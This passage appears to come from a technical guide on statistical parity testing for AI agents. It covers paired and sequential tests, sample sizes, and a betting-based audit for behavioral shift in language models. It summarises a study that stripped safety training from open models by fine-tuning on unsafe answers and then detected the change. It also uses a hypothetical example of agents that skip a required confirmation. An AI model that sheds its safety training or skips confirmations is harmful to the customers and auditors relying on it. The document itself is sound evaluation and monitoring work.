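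One simulation study tested how often 95% intervals contain the true accuracy. It drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, generated 200 sets of results for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and repeated the procedure five times. At 100 questions, the Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson interval and an interval from the Beta posterior with a uniform prior came close to 95%, even in the smallest samples.

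To compare two models, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing many values from each model's posterior, subtracting them in pairs and reading the interval from the differences. For two agents with 300 clean runs each, this gives a 90% interval of about ±0.76 pp, slightly narrower than Newcombe's. The posterior probability that the true rates differ by less than 0.5 pp is about 78%, so this method does not establish parity either.

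Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works well enough when its assumptions hold, but argue that nobody can easily tell in advance whether a sample is large enough, and that the alternatives are about as easy to use and no worse in large samples. Because Bayesian intervals depend on the prior, they also generated models that performed much better or worse than the uniform prior assumes. The coverage of the Bayesian intervals generally did not fall below that of the Wald intervals.

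The running example partly fits the objectors' view, because with 20 and 26 violations the better interval moved the upper limit by only 0.03 pp. But "a few hundred" items is not a safe threshold for rare violations. Only about 1% of the true rates in the main simulation were below 1%. For a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues calculated a much larger shortfall at 592 runs than the simulation showed at 100.

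### What a ratio margin costs

Testing parity within a margin on the ratio of two rates requires a certain number of violations, however many runs it takes to collect them. When violations are rare, the count in a window approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard error of the log ratio is then about √(1/c_A + 1/c_B), where c_A and c_B are the expected counts. If both agents have the same number of runs and the same true rate, they have the same expected count c, and the standard error is about √(2/c).

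Suppose the evaluator wants to rule out that B's rate is k times A's or more, with a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power. The test needs ln k to lie 1.645 standard errors above the observed value, and another 0.842 standard errors ensure that 80% of windows meet this condition. Therefore

ln k = 2.487 × √(2/c), so c = 2 × (2.487/ln k)².

For a doubling, k = 2 and c is about 26, which means about 52 violations across both agents. If each agent breaks the rule once per 1,000 runs, reaching that total takes about 26,000 runs per agent.

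| Ratio to rule out | Violations, both agents | Runs per agent at a 1% rate | Runs per agent at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 52 | 2,600 | 26,000 |
| 1.5 | 151 | 7,500 | 75,000 |
| 1.25 | 497 | 25,000 | 250,000 |

An exact version of the test uses only the two violation counts. If both agents do the same number of runs, B should account for half of all violations when the rates are equal and two thirds when B's rate is twice the other agent's. With 52 violations in total, the test rules out a doubling if B has at most 28 of them, which happens about 76% of the time when the rates are equal. In the running example, B has 26 of 46 violations, which gives an exact p-value of 0.10 instead of the approximate 0.07.

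These numbers assume that A and B are equally good. If B is in truth 20% worse, ruling out a doubling takes about 43,000 runs per agent at a rate near 0.1%, because the true ratio is closer to the margin. Ruling out a halving as well as a doubling takes about 36,000 if the rates are equal. A fixed margin of 0.1 pp, which also corresponds to a doubling at this rate, takes only about 12,000, because the limit does not depend on an uncertain estimate of A's rate. (Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce all these figures.)

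### Getting by with fewer runs

If the company cannot complete 26,000 runs per agent, it can choose tasks that provoke more violations. Suppose 2% of customers press the agent to skip the confirmation, and both agents break the rule in 5% of these conversations and almost never in others. The overall violation rate is then 0.1%. An evaluator who tests only the difficult conversations needs about 490 runs per agent to rule out a doubling of the violation rate.

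This saving assumes that the other 98% of conversations contribute almost no violations for either agent. If B broke the rule in 0.1% of them, its overall rate would double, and testing only the difficult tasks would not reveal it. By the rule of three, excluding a rate of 0.1% on ordinary tasks takes about 3,000 runs without a violation. Even so, a test on tasks that almost never cause a failure is not much use. Kadadekar acknowledges that his comparisons had almost no power for models that refused 97% to 98% of harmful requests, and he relied more on a model that refused 79%.

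An evaluator can also get more information from each run by counting near-misses, such as every conversation in which the agent prepares an account change before asking for confirmation, even if it then waits for the answer. If near-misses occur in 1% of runs and one in ten ends in a violation, they are ten times as common as violations, and the evaluator needs about a tenth as many runs. But the comparison is valid only if the same fraction of near-misses ends in a violation for both agents. If that fraction is one in ten for A and one in five for B, B breaks the rule twice as often as A even though their near-miss rates are equal.

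Prior information can replace some of the runs. If the company knows A's violation rate almost exactly from long service, only B's count is uncertain. When A's rate is 0.1%, about 13,000 runs of B can rule out a doubling. This assumes that today's tasks and grading match those behind A's historical rate.

The evaluator can also start with an informative prior for B. A Beta(1, 999) prior has a mean of 0.1% and adds about as much information as 1,000 clean runs. After 300 clean runs, the upper 95% limit for B's rate would be 0.23%, compared with 0.99% without prior information, so most of the apparent evidence would come from the prior. Bowyer and colleagues warn that the information needed for a good prior is usually unavailable or unreliable. If the evaluator expects B to break the rule rarely because A, the system it would replace, rarely does, the prior already builds in much of the parity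 that the test is supposed to establish.

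## When both systems face the same tasks

The intervals and sample sizes so far have treated A's runs and B's runs as two separate samples. In a test environment, an evaluator can usually give both agents the same 2,000 tasks instead. Some conversations tempt almost any agent to skip the confirmation, and a window may by chance contain many of them or few. If both agents face the same ones, most of that luck cancels out of the difference between them. (In live service it can't cancel, because each customer talks to only one agent.)

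The tasks have to be the same. When Singh compared compressed models with their originals, he required identical prompts for both models in each comparison. In 36 of the 2,055 comparisons he had listed, the two published runs had no test items in common, and no one could have told this from the reported accuracies.

### The table of paired outcomes

For each task, the evaluator notes which of the agents broke the account rule. Suppose the results are:

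| | B violates | B keeps the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violates | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| A keeps the rule | 12 | 1,968 | 1,980 |
| Total | 26 | 1,974 | 2,000 |

The totals are still 20 and 26 violations. On 18 tasks, exactly one agent broke the rule. These tasks are *discordant*, and their share of the window, 0.9%, is the *discordance rate*, p_d.

To get the standard error, let Dᵢ be 1 if only B violates on task i, −1 if only A does, and 0 if both or neither do. The average of Dᵢ is (12 − 6)/2,000, the familiar difference of 0.3 pp. The square of Dᵢ is 1 on every discordant task and 0 on all others, so its average is p_d. The variance of Dᵢ is the average square minus the squared average, and the standard error of the difference d is therefore

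√((p_d − d²)/n) = √((0.009 − 0.000009)/2,000) = 0.212 pp.

With separate samples it was 0.337 pp. The gain comes from the 14 tasks on which both agents failed. If their violations had been unrelated, they would have coincided on 0.26 tasks on average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expresses the same gain through the correlation between the two systems' scores:

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation.

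The correlation here is 0.61. To use this version, a reader needs only the two published standard errors and the correlation, which Miller recommends reporting.

The 90% interval for the difference narrows from between −0.25 and +0.85 pp to between −0.05 and +0.65 pp. The agents are still equivalent at ±1 pp, and the result at ±0.5 pp is still inconclusive. Even complete overlap would not have changed the second result. If B had broken the rule on all of the 20 tasks where A did and on six others, the interval would have ended at 0.501 pp, because the observed difference is already 0.3 pp.

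Pairing does change the conclusion when the margin is a ratio. It reduces the standard error of the log ratio from 0.296 to √(18/(20 × 26)) = 0.186, so the 90% interval for the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.96 to 1.77. The paired data rule out a doubling (p = 0.01), which the separate samples could not (p = 0.07).

When there are no discordant tasks, the formula fails because it gives a standard error of zero, but the rule of three still applies. If there is no task on which only B commits a violation, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that B's violation rate exceeds A's by less than 3/n. About 600 tasks without any disagreement are therefore enough for equivalence at ±0.5 pp, however often both agents failed together.

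### McNemar's test

If A and B have equal violation rates, a discordant task is as likely to be a failure by A alone as by B alone. *McNemar's test*, which OpenAI applied in its system card, therefore treats each discordant task as a fair coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 18 tosses is 0.119, and doubling it to cover both directions gives an exact p-value of 0.24. The approximate version of the test compares (12 − 6)²/18 = 2.0 with a chi-square distribution and gives 0.16, but it is less reliable with so few discordant tasks.

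The approximate and exact versions of the test can disagree in large samples too. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared two models whose scores differed by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. The approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049, and the exact test gave 0.054.

McNemar's test is a test for a difference, so a large p-value is no more evidence of parity than before. Here it is easy to see why. The same 12 and 6 discordant tasks give the same p-value in a window of any size:

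| Tasks | Difference | McNemar p-value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0 pp | 0.24 | −0.5 to +6.5 pp |
| 2,000 | 0.3 pp | 0.24 | −0.05 to +0.65 pp |
| 20,000 | 0.03 pp | 0.24 | −0.005 to +0.065 pp |

Only the last window shows equivalence at ±0.5 pp. McNemar's test does not use the tasks on which both agents follow the rule, but a parity test has to count them because a margin in percentage points is a share of all tasks.

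### What a sensitive test for degradation finds

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided McNemar test to check whether a change that makes a language model cheaper to run has also made it less accurate. The test counts the questions that only the original model answers correctly and those that only the changed model does. The p-value is the probability that the original would win at least this many of those questions if a fair coin decided each one. In the running example, testing whether B is worse would give a p-value of 0.12.

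Kübler and colleagues ran several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, and versions of the larger Llama 3.3 70B on 20,282. Some versions should have matched the baseline exactly. But when the same model was run again with the same command at temperature zero, where its output is meant to be deterministic, its answers still changed from right to wrong or back on 1.3% of questions. Using different serving software or hardware raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. The researchers attribute these changes to rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of the additions affects the result. That order depends on the hardware, the software and which other requests the server is handling.

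The intervals in this table are calculated from their published standard errors:

| Compared with the original model | Questions flipped | Accuracy lost | One-sided p-value | 90% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same command again | 1.3% | −0.02 pp | 0.63 | −0.14 to +0.10 pp |
| 8B, older hardware | 2.7% | −0.14 pp | 0.92 | −0.30 to +0.02 pp |
| 8B, 8-bit weights and activations | 8.7% | −0.04 pp | 0.60 | −0.35 to +0.27 pp |
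| 8B, 8-bit attention | 9.0% | 0.79 pp | 0.00002 | +0.48 to +1.10 pp |
| 70B, 8-bit attention | 4.2% | 0.29 pp | 0.025 | +0.06 to +0.52 pp |
| 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 3.2% | 0.20 pp | 0.063 | −0.01 to +0.41 pp |

The loss of 0.79 pp is beyond reasonable doubt, but the loss of 0.29 pp is less certain. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of three ways of combining the benchmarks gives a p-value below 0.05, which could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time. Correcting for three tests would require a p-value below 0.017, and the smallest for the 0.29 pp loss was 0.025. Without pairing, the standard error for two independent samples of this size would have been about 0.49 pp and the one-sided p-value about 0.28, so the test would not have detected this loss.

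The test is for detecting degradation and does not certify parity. The 8B model with 8-bit attention is significantly worse than the original, yet the two are equivalent at Singh's margin of ±2 pp. The last model in the table was not flagged, although its loss may be as large as 0.4 pp. Kübler and colleagues caution that a model that barely passes might still have lost some accuracy. Because they publish standard errors, readers can check for parity using their own margin. At ±1 pp, all the models in the table pass except the 8B model with 8-bit attention.

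The reruns also show that a few discordant tasks don't prove that anything has changed. Some of the 18 in the running example might have appeared even if the company had compared A with itself.

### How many shared tasks a parity claim needs

In a paired comparison the required number of tasks depends on the discordance rate. Singh calculates it as

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p_d/m²,

where 1.645 is the critical value of each one-sided test and 0.842 is meant to give 80% power when the true difference is zero. For p_d he took the rates at which compressed models and their originals disagreed in his 1,707 comparisons. The median was 12%, so a margin of 2 pp requires 1,855 items. If the same runs are treated as independent samples, the formula gives 7,722.

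The power term is too small. Singh's appendix explains why 1.645 is the right critical value for TOST, but does not justify 0.842. That value would be correct if only one of the two tests had to reject. When the true difference is zero, the estimate can miss the band on either side, and the probability that both tests reject is

2Φ(m/SE − 1.645) − 1.

For the equivalence test to pass two identical models 80% of the time, Φ must be 0.9, so 1.282 replaces 0.842. This raises the requirement by 39%, to about 2,570 items. With 1,855 items, the test passes identical models only 60% of the time. Singh's 1,855 is correct for a non-inferiority test, which is one-sided.

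| Benchmark | Median discordance | Singh, independent samples | Singh, paired | Paired, with 1.282 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 3.4% | 7,617 | 519 | 720 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 4.8% | 7,233 | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 2,671 | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 7,727 | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 7,722 | 1,855 | 2,570 |

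The correction would raise the figures for independent samples by the same 39%, so pairing keeps the roughly fourfold overall advantage that Singh reports. Singh also says that detecting a difference as large as the margin takes more items than certifying equivalence within it, but the correction reverses this. Detecting a difference of 2 pp takes about 2,355 items, fewer than the 2,570 needed to certify equivalence within 2 pp. In his audit of published claims, the GPTQ paper's evaluation is still the only one that is too small, but it would have needed about 2,780 items rather than 2,010.

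GPQA is harder than MMLU for the models in Singh's collection, yet it needs about a third as many items, because compression changes fewer of its answers from right to wrong or back. Difficulty is thus a poor guide to how many items are needed, and the evaluator has to estimate the discordance rate, for example from a pilot. That estimate may be far from the true rate. The middle half of Singh's comparisons had rates from 6.4% to 22.5%, which correspond to about 1,380 to 4,820 items at ±2 pp.

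For the account rule, with a discordance rate of 0.9% and a margin of 0.5 pp, showing equivalence with 80% power takes about 3,100 shared tasks, compared with about 7,800 per agent for separate samples. The window of 2,000 shared tasks had about a 52% chance of showing equivalence, while 2,000 separate tasks per agent would have had almost none. These figures assume the agents' true violation rates are equal. If B breaks the rule 0.3 pp more often than A, only 0.2 pp of the margin is left, and 80% power takes about 13,900 shared tasks.

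Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping items that are unlikely to flip, to save effort. They ran a model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers. Leaving out the questions it always or never got right almost halved the set and kept 89% of the flips caused by 8-bit attention. This works for detecting a loss, because McNemar's test uses only the flips. In a parity test, however, dropping items changes what the margin means. A difference of 0.3 pp over 2,000 tasks becomes 0.6 pp over the 1,000 most likely to flip, so the evaluator has to either double the margin or keep dividing by 2,000. Dividing by 2,000 assumes that the agents would have agreed on every dropped task, but in the MMLU-Pro trial the dropped questions contained 11% of the flips.

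### A shortcut that halves the sample

An evaluator who has only a sample-size calculator for independent samples may multiply its result by one minus the correlation. Kotawala shows that this can give half the correct number. In his example, a test for a difference between models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 requires 1,028 shared questions, but the shortcut gives 515.

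If both systems have a rate near r and their results have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference on one item is about 2r(1 − r)(1 − ρ), where the factor of 2 arises because both systems vary. The shortcut of multiplying a calculator's sample size by 1 − ρ loses this factor if the calculator's formula includes the variance of only one system. For rates of 65% and 60%, Kotawala reports that three of the five tools and formulas he compared, including G\*Power and an R package, return 736 per group. Two independent groups need about 1,470 each, so the right answer here is about 1,470 × 0.7, or 1,030. It is worth trying this example in a calculator before relying on it.

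With half the sample needed for 80% power, a test for a difference has about 51% power and an equivalence test has about 33%.

Kotawala also compared 40 pairs of different language models, for which pairing cut the required sample by a median factor of 2.15. That is less than Singh's fourfold saving, as one would expect, since a compressed model resembles its original more closely than it resembles a competitor. (Kotawala describes Miller's sample-size formula as one for unpaired samples, but it subtracts the covariance between the two models and so is a paired formula.)

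### Running each task more than once

Miller's formula also covers repeated runs. Each system does every task K times, and the evaluator averages its runs on a task before subtracting. Which run of A goes with which run of B therefore doesn't matter. The squared standard error of the difference becomes

(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/n,

where ω² is the variance between tasks of the difference in the two systems' violation probabilities, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure how unpredictable each system is on a given task. More runs shrink only the last two terms. In one of Miller's invented examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 pp. With unlimited runs it would still be about 6.6 pp.

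How much the company would gain depends on why its 18 discordant tasks were discordant, and the table of paired outcomes fits two explanations. Perhaps about 37 tasks can lead either agent to commit a violation, and A does so 54% of the time and B 70%. Or perhaps each agent behaves the same way every time it repeats a task.

| | One run of 2,000 tasks | Five runs of 2,000 tasks | One run of 10,000 tasks |
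|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents unpredictable on 37 tasks | 0.212 pp | 0.104 pp | 0.095 pp |
| Each agent always acts the same on a task | 0.212 pp | 0.212 pp | 0.095 pp |

If the agents' behaviour varies from run to run and the difference stays at 0.3 pp, five runs per task give a 90% interval of 0.13 to 0.47 pp, and the agents are equivalent at ±0.5 pp. If their behaviour is fixed, the extra 8,000 runs per agent add no information. Running A a second time on the same tasks would show which explanation is closer, since its results would differ on about 18 tasks if its behaviour varies and on none if it is fixed. New tasks are at least as good as repeated ones either way, so repetition makes sense mainly when new tasks take a lot of work to write.

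Lowering the temperature makes runs more repeatable, but Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the system at low temperature. A lower temperature changes the system's behaviour, and it can replace random variation between runs, which repetition would average out, with fixed differences between tasks that remain however often each task is run. For a replacement decision, the agents should run at the temperature they will have in service.

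### Clusters of related tasks

Test tasks are often variants of one another. An engineer might write 200 scripts and have a language model produce ten variants of each. If B mishandles one script, it will probably fail on several of that script's variants, so the 2,000 tasks provide less information than 2,000 unrelated ones.

Miller's clustered formula deals with this by adding up the deviations Dᵢ − d within each family before squaring:

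SE = (1/n) × √(sum over families of (sum of the deviations in the family)²).

If each of the 18 discordant tasks belongs to a different script, the standard error is 0.211 pp, practically the same as before. If B's 12 solo violations instead come from three scripts, four from each, and A's six come from two scripts, three from each, the standard error is 0.406 pp, larger than for two separate samples of unrelated tasks. The 90% interval then runs from −0.37 to +0.97 pp, so the agents are only just equivalent at ±1 pp. This interval is itself rough, because all the disagreements come from only five scripts.

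Ignoring clusters is a worse mistake than ignoring pairing. An evaluator who ignores pairing may miss parity that exists, because the interval is normally too wide. Ignoring clusters makes the interval too narrow, and if the true standard error is 1.9 times the reported one, as in this example, an agent that is worse by exactly the margin passes about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

Factors of this size occur in practice. For a single model's score, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the simple ones on DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages. The factor was only 1.10 on the RACE-H benchmark. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports average factors between 1.4 and 2.1 in simulations.

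The difference between two models can be clustered even when nobody designed families into the test. Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by their 14 subjects and compared neighbouring models in the top ten. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 pp apart, but the gap varied so widely between subjects that the number of questions needed to detect it rose from 432 to 13,621. Kotawala presents this as a sensitivity analysis, and under other groupings between five and nine of the nine pairs were unresolved. The calculation treats the 14 subjects as a sample from many possible ones. If the company's tasks already cover every kind of request its customers make, in the right proportions, its calculation need not allow for chance in which kinds were included. It still needs to allow for chance in the choice of scripts, because next month's customers will not follow the same ones.

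*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives a non-inferiority test for two models on the same clustered data. The evaluator fixes the margin in advance and estimates the variance from cluster totals, without assuming how items within a cluster are related. The test also works for measures other than simple averages, such as the F₁ score, which combines a classifier's missed cases and false alarms. For violation rates, the variance reduces to Miller's clustered formula. In the example with five troublesome scripts, the statistic at a margin of 1 pp is (0.3 − 1)/0.406 = −1.73, with a p-value of 0.04, so B passes at the 5% level but fails at 2.5%.

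The theory behind this test requires independent clusters whose size stays limited as their number grows. Two hundred scripts with ten variants each meet these requirements reasonably well, but 14 subjects with about 860 questions each do not.

Another option is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between clusters and between tasks separately. Mandujano Reyes shows that such a model can reproduce Miller's formulas if it has a term for each question as well as for each cluster. In his comparison of six models on 1,497 questions, leaving out the question term discarded the pairing and gave a standard error of 1.57 pp for a difference. Including it gave 1.30 pp, close to the 1.28 pp from the direct paired formula. He also found that on weakly clustered yes-or-no data the software may estimate both kinds of variation as zero and so miss the clustering. That is a real risk with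 only 18 discordant tasks, so Miller's formula, which needs no fitting, is safer.

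## The evaluation window: when to stop and how often to look

The intervals and tests so far assume that the evaluator chose the number of runs beforehand and looked at the results once, at the end. But evaluators often watch the counts come in and stop when the answer looks clear, or compare new results with records from months ago, and either habit can lead them to declare parity when the systems actually differ.

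The preregistered plan for a window should therefore fix five things:

- **Tasks or traffic:** a set of test tasks or live conversations, and the rule for choosing them.
- **Number of runs:** how many each agent does, or the maximum if the window may end early.
- **Dates:** for live traffic, whole weeks if weekend customers ask for different things.
- **Versions:** both agents, their tools and the grader, and what to do if one of them changes.
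- **Stopping rule:** when the evaluator will look at the results, and which results end the window.

Providers can update a model without notice. In *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing whether an updated agent has become worse, Bhardwaj (2026) warns that this may happen in the middle of a test and recommends windows shorter than the usual time between updates. If an update happens during the window, the evaluator should not pool the runs from before and after it, because they describe different systems.

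### Old records or simultaneous runs

The company already has records of A's conversations, so it could save half the runs by testing only B. Bhardwaj considers this comparison valid, but his proof assumes that the stored runs come from the same distribution as new ones. That assumption is plausible on a fixed set of test tasks if the tools, the grader and the served model have not changed, but it often fails on live traffic.

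Suppose agents A and B both break the account rule in 10% of conversations in which the customer presses them to skip the confirmation, and never in others. When the company recorded A, 10% of customers pressed it to do so, so A's violation rate was 1.0%. B goes into service after a price rise, when 15% of customers press it, so its rate is 1.5%. B looks half a percentage point worse even though the two agents behave identically when pressed.

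A change in traffic can also hide a difference. If B breaks the rule in 20% of conversations where customers press it, but only 5% of customers now do so, its overall rate is 1.0%, the same as in A's records. More runs would not help in either case, because they only narrow the interval around the wrong difference.

If the company instead runs both agents over the same weeks and assigns customers to them at random, a change in traffic affects both. If it can no longer run A, it can compare the agents within each type of conversation and give each type the same weight for both agents. This corrects only for types that the old records identify.

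### Five looks at a 5% test

Suppose the evaluator tests for a difference after 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 tasks per agent, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. If the agents have equal violation rates, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one across the five tests is about 14%. It would be 23% if each test used new data, but each later test includes the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

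Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the error for equally spaced looks at normally distributed data:

| Looks at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

The last row means that an evaluator who never stops looking will eventually find a significant difference between two identical agents. Repeated looks also raise error rates for yes-or-no outcomes. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports rates above 8% with two looks and above 11% with four.

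Peeking also raises the chance of detecting a real difference, as *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out. But an evaluator could get the same benefit from a single test at a looser significance level, and readers would then know the error rate.

### Stopping as soon as parity passes

Repeated looks raise the chance of falsely declaring parity in the same way. Suppose B is worse than A by exactly the margin, and the evaluator runs a non-inferiority test at the 5% level at each of the five looks. If the evaluator stops as soon as B passes, B passes about 13% of the time. With unlimited looks, B would be certain to pass.

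For equivalence, the inflation is smaller in small windows because the first looks are too imprecise to pass. After 400 tasks per agent, the running example's 90% interval would be about 2.5 pp wide, too wide to fit within a band of ±1 pp. Larger windows lose this protection because even their first looks can be precise enough to pass.

Stopping early because B looks bad can only lower the rate of false parity, since it removes some windows in which B might later have passed, though it will sometimes reject a good agent. The company can therefore withdraw B after a run of serious violations without any statistical correction, but it needs one if it wants the option to declare parity early.

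### Limits for planned looks

A *group-sequential* test allows a fixed number of looks and sets a stricter limit at each than a single test would, so that the overall chance of a false positive is 5%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes two classic versions for equally spaced looks. Pocock's uses the same limit at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's starts with a very strict limit and relaxes it in proportion to 1/√(runs so far).

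For a non-inferiority test with five looks, the margin must lie at least this many standard errors above the observed difference:

| Tasks per agent | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.645 | 2.12 | 3.92 |
| 800 | 1.645 | 2.12 | 2.77 |
| 1,200 | 1.645 | 2.12 | 2.26 |
| 1,600 | 1.645 | 2.12 | 1.96 |
| 2,000 | 1.645 | 2.12 | 1.75 |

In the running example, the margin of 1 pp is 2.08 standard errors above the observed difference of 0.3 pp. B still passes at the last look with O'Brien–Fleming limits, but not with Pocock's. An evaluator who chose Pocock's limits hoping to finish early could end with an inconclusive result from data that would have passed at a single look.

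To keep 80% power, the evaluator has to raise the maximum number of runs by about 25% with Pocock's limits and 4% with O'Brien and Fleming's. The increase is smaller with only one early look. In the A/B-testing article's example, O'Brien–Fleming limits raised the maximum sample from 500 to between 502 and 519, depending on which results could end the test early. However, the window often ends before the maximum, and Pocock's limits make a very early stop more likely. Both sets of limits require the evaluator to declare the number and spacing of the looks in advance.

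### Wald's sequential test

After every run, Abraham Wald's 1945 *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) compares how well two specific hypotheses predict the results so far.

Suppose the company knows from long service that A's violation rate is 1%, and a rate of 2% would disqualify B. The evaluator starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after each of B's runs:

- A clean run multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, because a good agent is slightly more likely to produce one.
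- A violation multiplies it by 0.01/0.02, or one half.

For a 5% chance of falsely declaring parity and 80% power, Wald's approximate limits pass B when the likelihood ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16 and fail it when the ratio drops to 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. An agent with no violations passes after 274 runs, and each violation takes about 68 clean runs to offset.

A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 970. The SPRT needs about 610 on average if B's rate is 1%, and about 340 if it is 2%. No test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average in either case.

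These are averages, and a single test can take much longer. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* reports that manufacturers used the SPRT for quality control in the Second World War, but that clinical trials rarely adopted it. It suggests this is because the test may never end when the truth lies between the two hypotheses. If the runs are independent, the test always ends, but no fixed number of runs is guaranteed to be enough. The evaluator can set a maximum number of runs and report an inconclusive result if the test reaches it, which does not increase the chance of falsely declaring parity.

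### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% interval has its stated coverage at a single look chosen in advance. A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every run, with a 95% probability that they all contain the true value. Equivalently, the interval is valid no matter when the evaluator stops (*Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance*, 2023).

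The evaluator can therefore declare parity the first time the interval lies inside the tolerance band. If the true difference is outside the band, this can happen only when the interval fails to contain it. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows that these intervals typically shrink towards zero width and eventually exclude every wrong value. An agent whose true difference is inside the band will therefore eventually pass if the company keeps testing.

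Being able to stop at any time makes the intervals wider. A common type of 90% confidence sequence, tuned to be narrowest at 2,000 tasks, extends 2.76 standard errors to each side at that point, compared with 1.645 for the ordinary interval. In the running example it would span −0.63 to +1.23 pp, so the evaluator could not declare the agents equivalent at ±1 pp. Matching the ordinary interval's width takes about 2.8 times as many runs. Group-sequential limits are the better choice for an evaluator who can commit to five looks, while confidence sequences suit monitoring with no planned end.

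### A betting test for changed behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of continuous testing to AI systems in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They imagine a regulator who has certified a model and wants to know whether the version behind the provider's interface still behaves the same. The test needs no access to the model's internals. It sends each prompt to both versions at the same time, and a scoring function rates each response from 0 to 1 on a property such as toxicity.

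The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis that the two distributions of scores differ by no more than a tolerance ε. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, tries to tell the two versions apart by their scores. If the baseline's response scores b and the current model's scores b′, the wealth is multiplied by the *betting score*

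S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/exp(ε).

Suppose ε is 0.01, and the network outputs 0.2 for the baseline's score and −0.1 for the current model's. The wealth grows by a factor of 1.3/1.01, or about 1.29. If the outputs were swapped, the wealth would shrink to about 0.69 of its value.

Richter and colleagues define the distance between the versions as the largest average gap φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network of the permitted kind can achieve. If the distance is at most ε, the betting score averages at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never more than 1, so the bettor cannot make money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the test therefore reports a change when the wealth reaches 20, and it can check after every prompt. If the wealth grew steadily by 1% per prompt, this would take about 300 prompts.

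### Detection and false alarms

In the main experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) by training them on unsafe answers. They saved ten altered versions of each model and compared them with the original on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. With ε = 0 and at most 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change almost 80% of the time even in the Llama versions closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more.

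To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. They also checked what would happen if an evaluator repeated an ordinary test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for a difference between two distributions, after every 25 prompts:

| Share of 24 trials with a false alarm | Llama 3 | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
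| Repeated ordinary test | 8.3% | 0% | 8.3% |

The counts are one false alarm in 72 trials against four, too few to show much of a difference. Checking the results up to 160 times should have raised the ordinary test's error rate far more. A likely reason it didn't is that both responses answer the same prompt, which makes their scores more alike than the ordinary test assumes. The proof supports the betting test more strongly than this comparison does.

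Richter and colleagues also tested five versions of Llama 3 that they had trained on unrelated tasks, such as translation or writing code, and all five had become more toxic. With a small ε, the test detected all five in all 24 trials, and detection fell as ε approached the estimated true distance. For one version, the test gave a false alarm in 3 of 24 trials at two settings of ε above that distance. Richter and colleagues put the probability of this at 8.6% at most, but that figure is for exactly three false alarms. The figure for three or more is 11.6%, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

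### What the tolerance ε measures

If the scoring function gives 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the distance is proportional to the difference in violation rates, and ε acts as a tolerance band. For toxicity scores, ε has no such direct meaning. Richter and colleagues set the strictest ε, 0.0038, to the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. Like any margin based on a system's own variation, this one has the weakness that it does not measure how much harm a change would do.

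The estimated distance also depends on the amount of data used to train the network. In a case study of altered versions of Llama 3, the estimate kept rising as training data was added and had not levelled off even with the full set of prompts. Richter and colleagues therefore estimate the distance with about as much data as the test itself will use. An auditor who reuses an ε from another study also has to match that study's network and number of prompts.

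### Why silence is not parity

This test's null hypothesis is that the versions are within tolerance, so a wealth that never reaches 20 is no better evidence of parity than a non-significant difference. The wealth may have stayed below 20 because the test had too few prompts or a poorly trained network.

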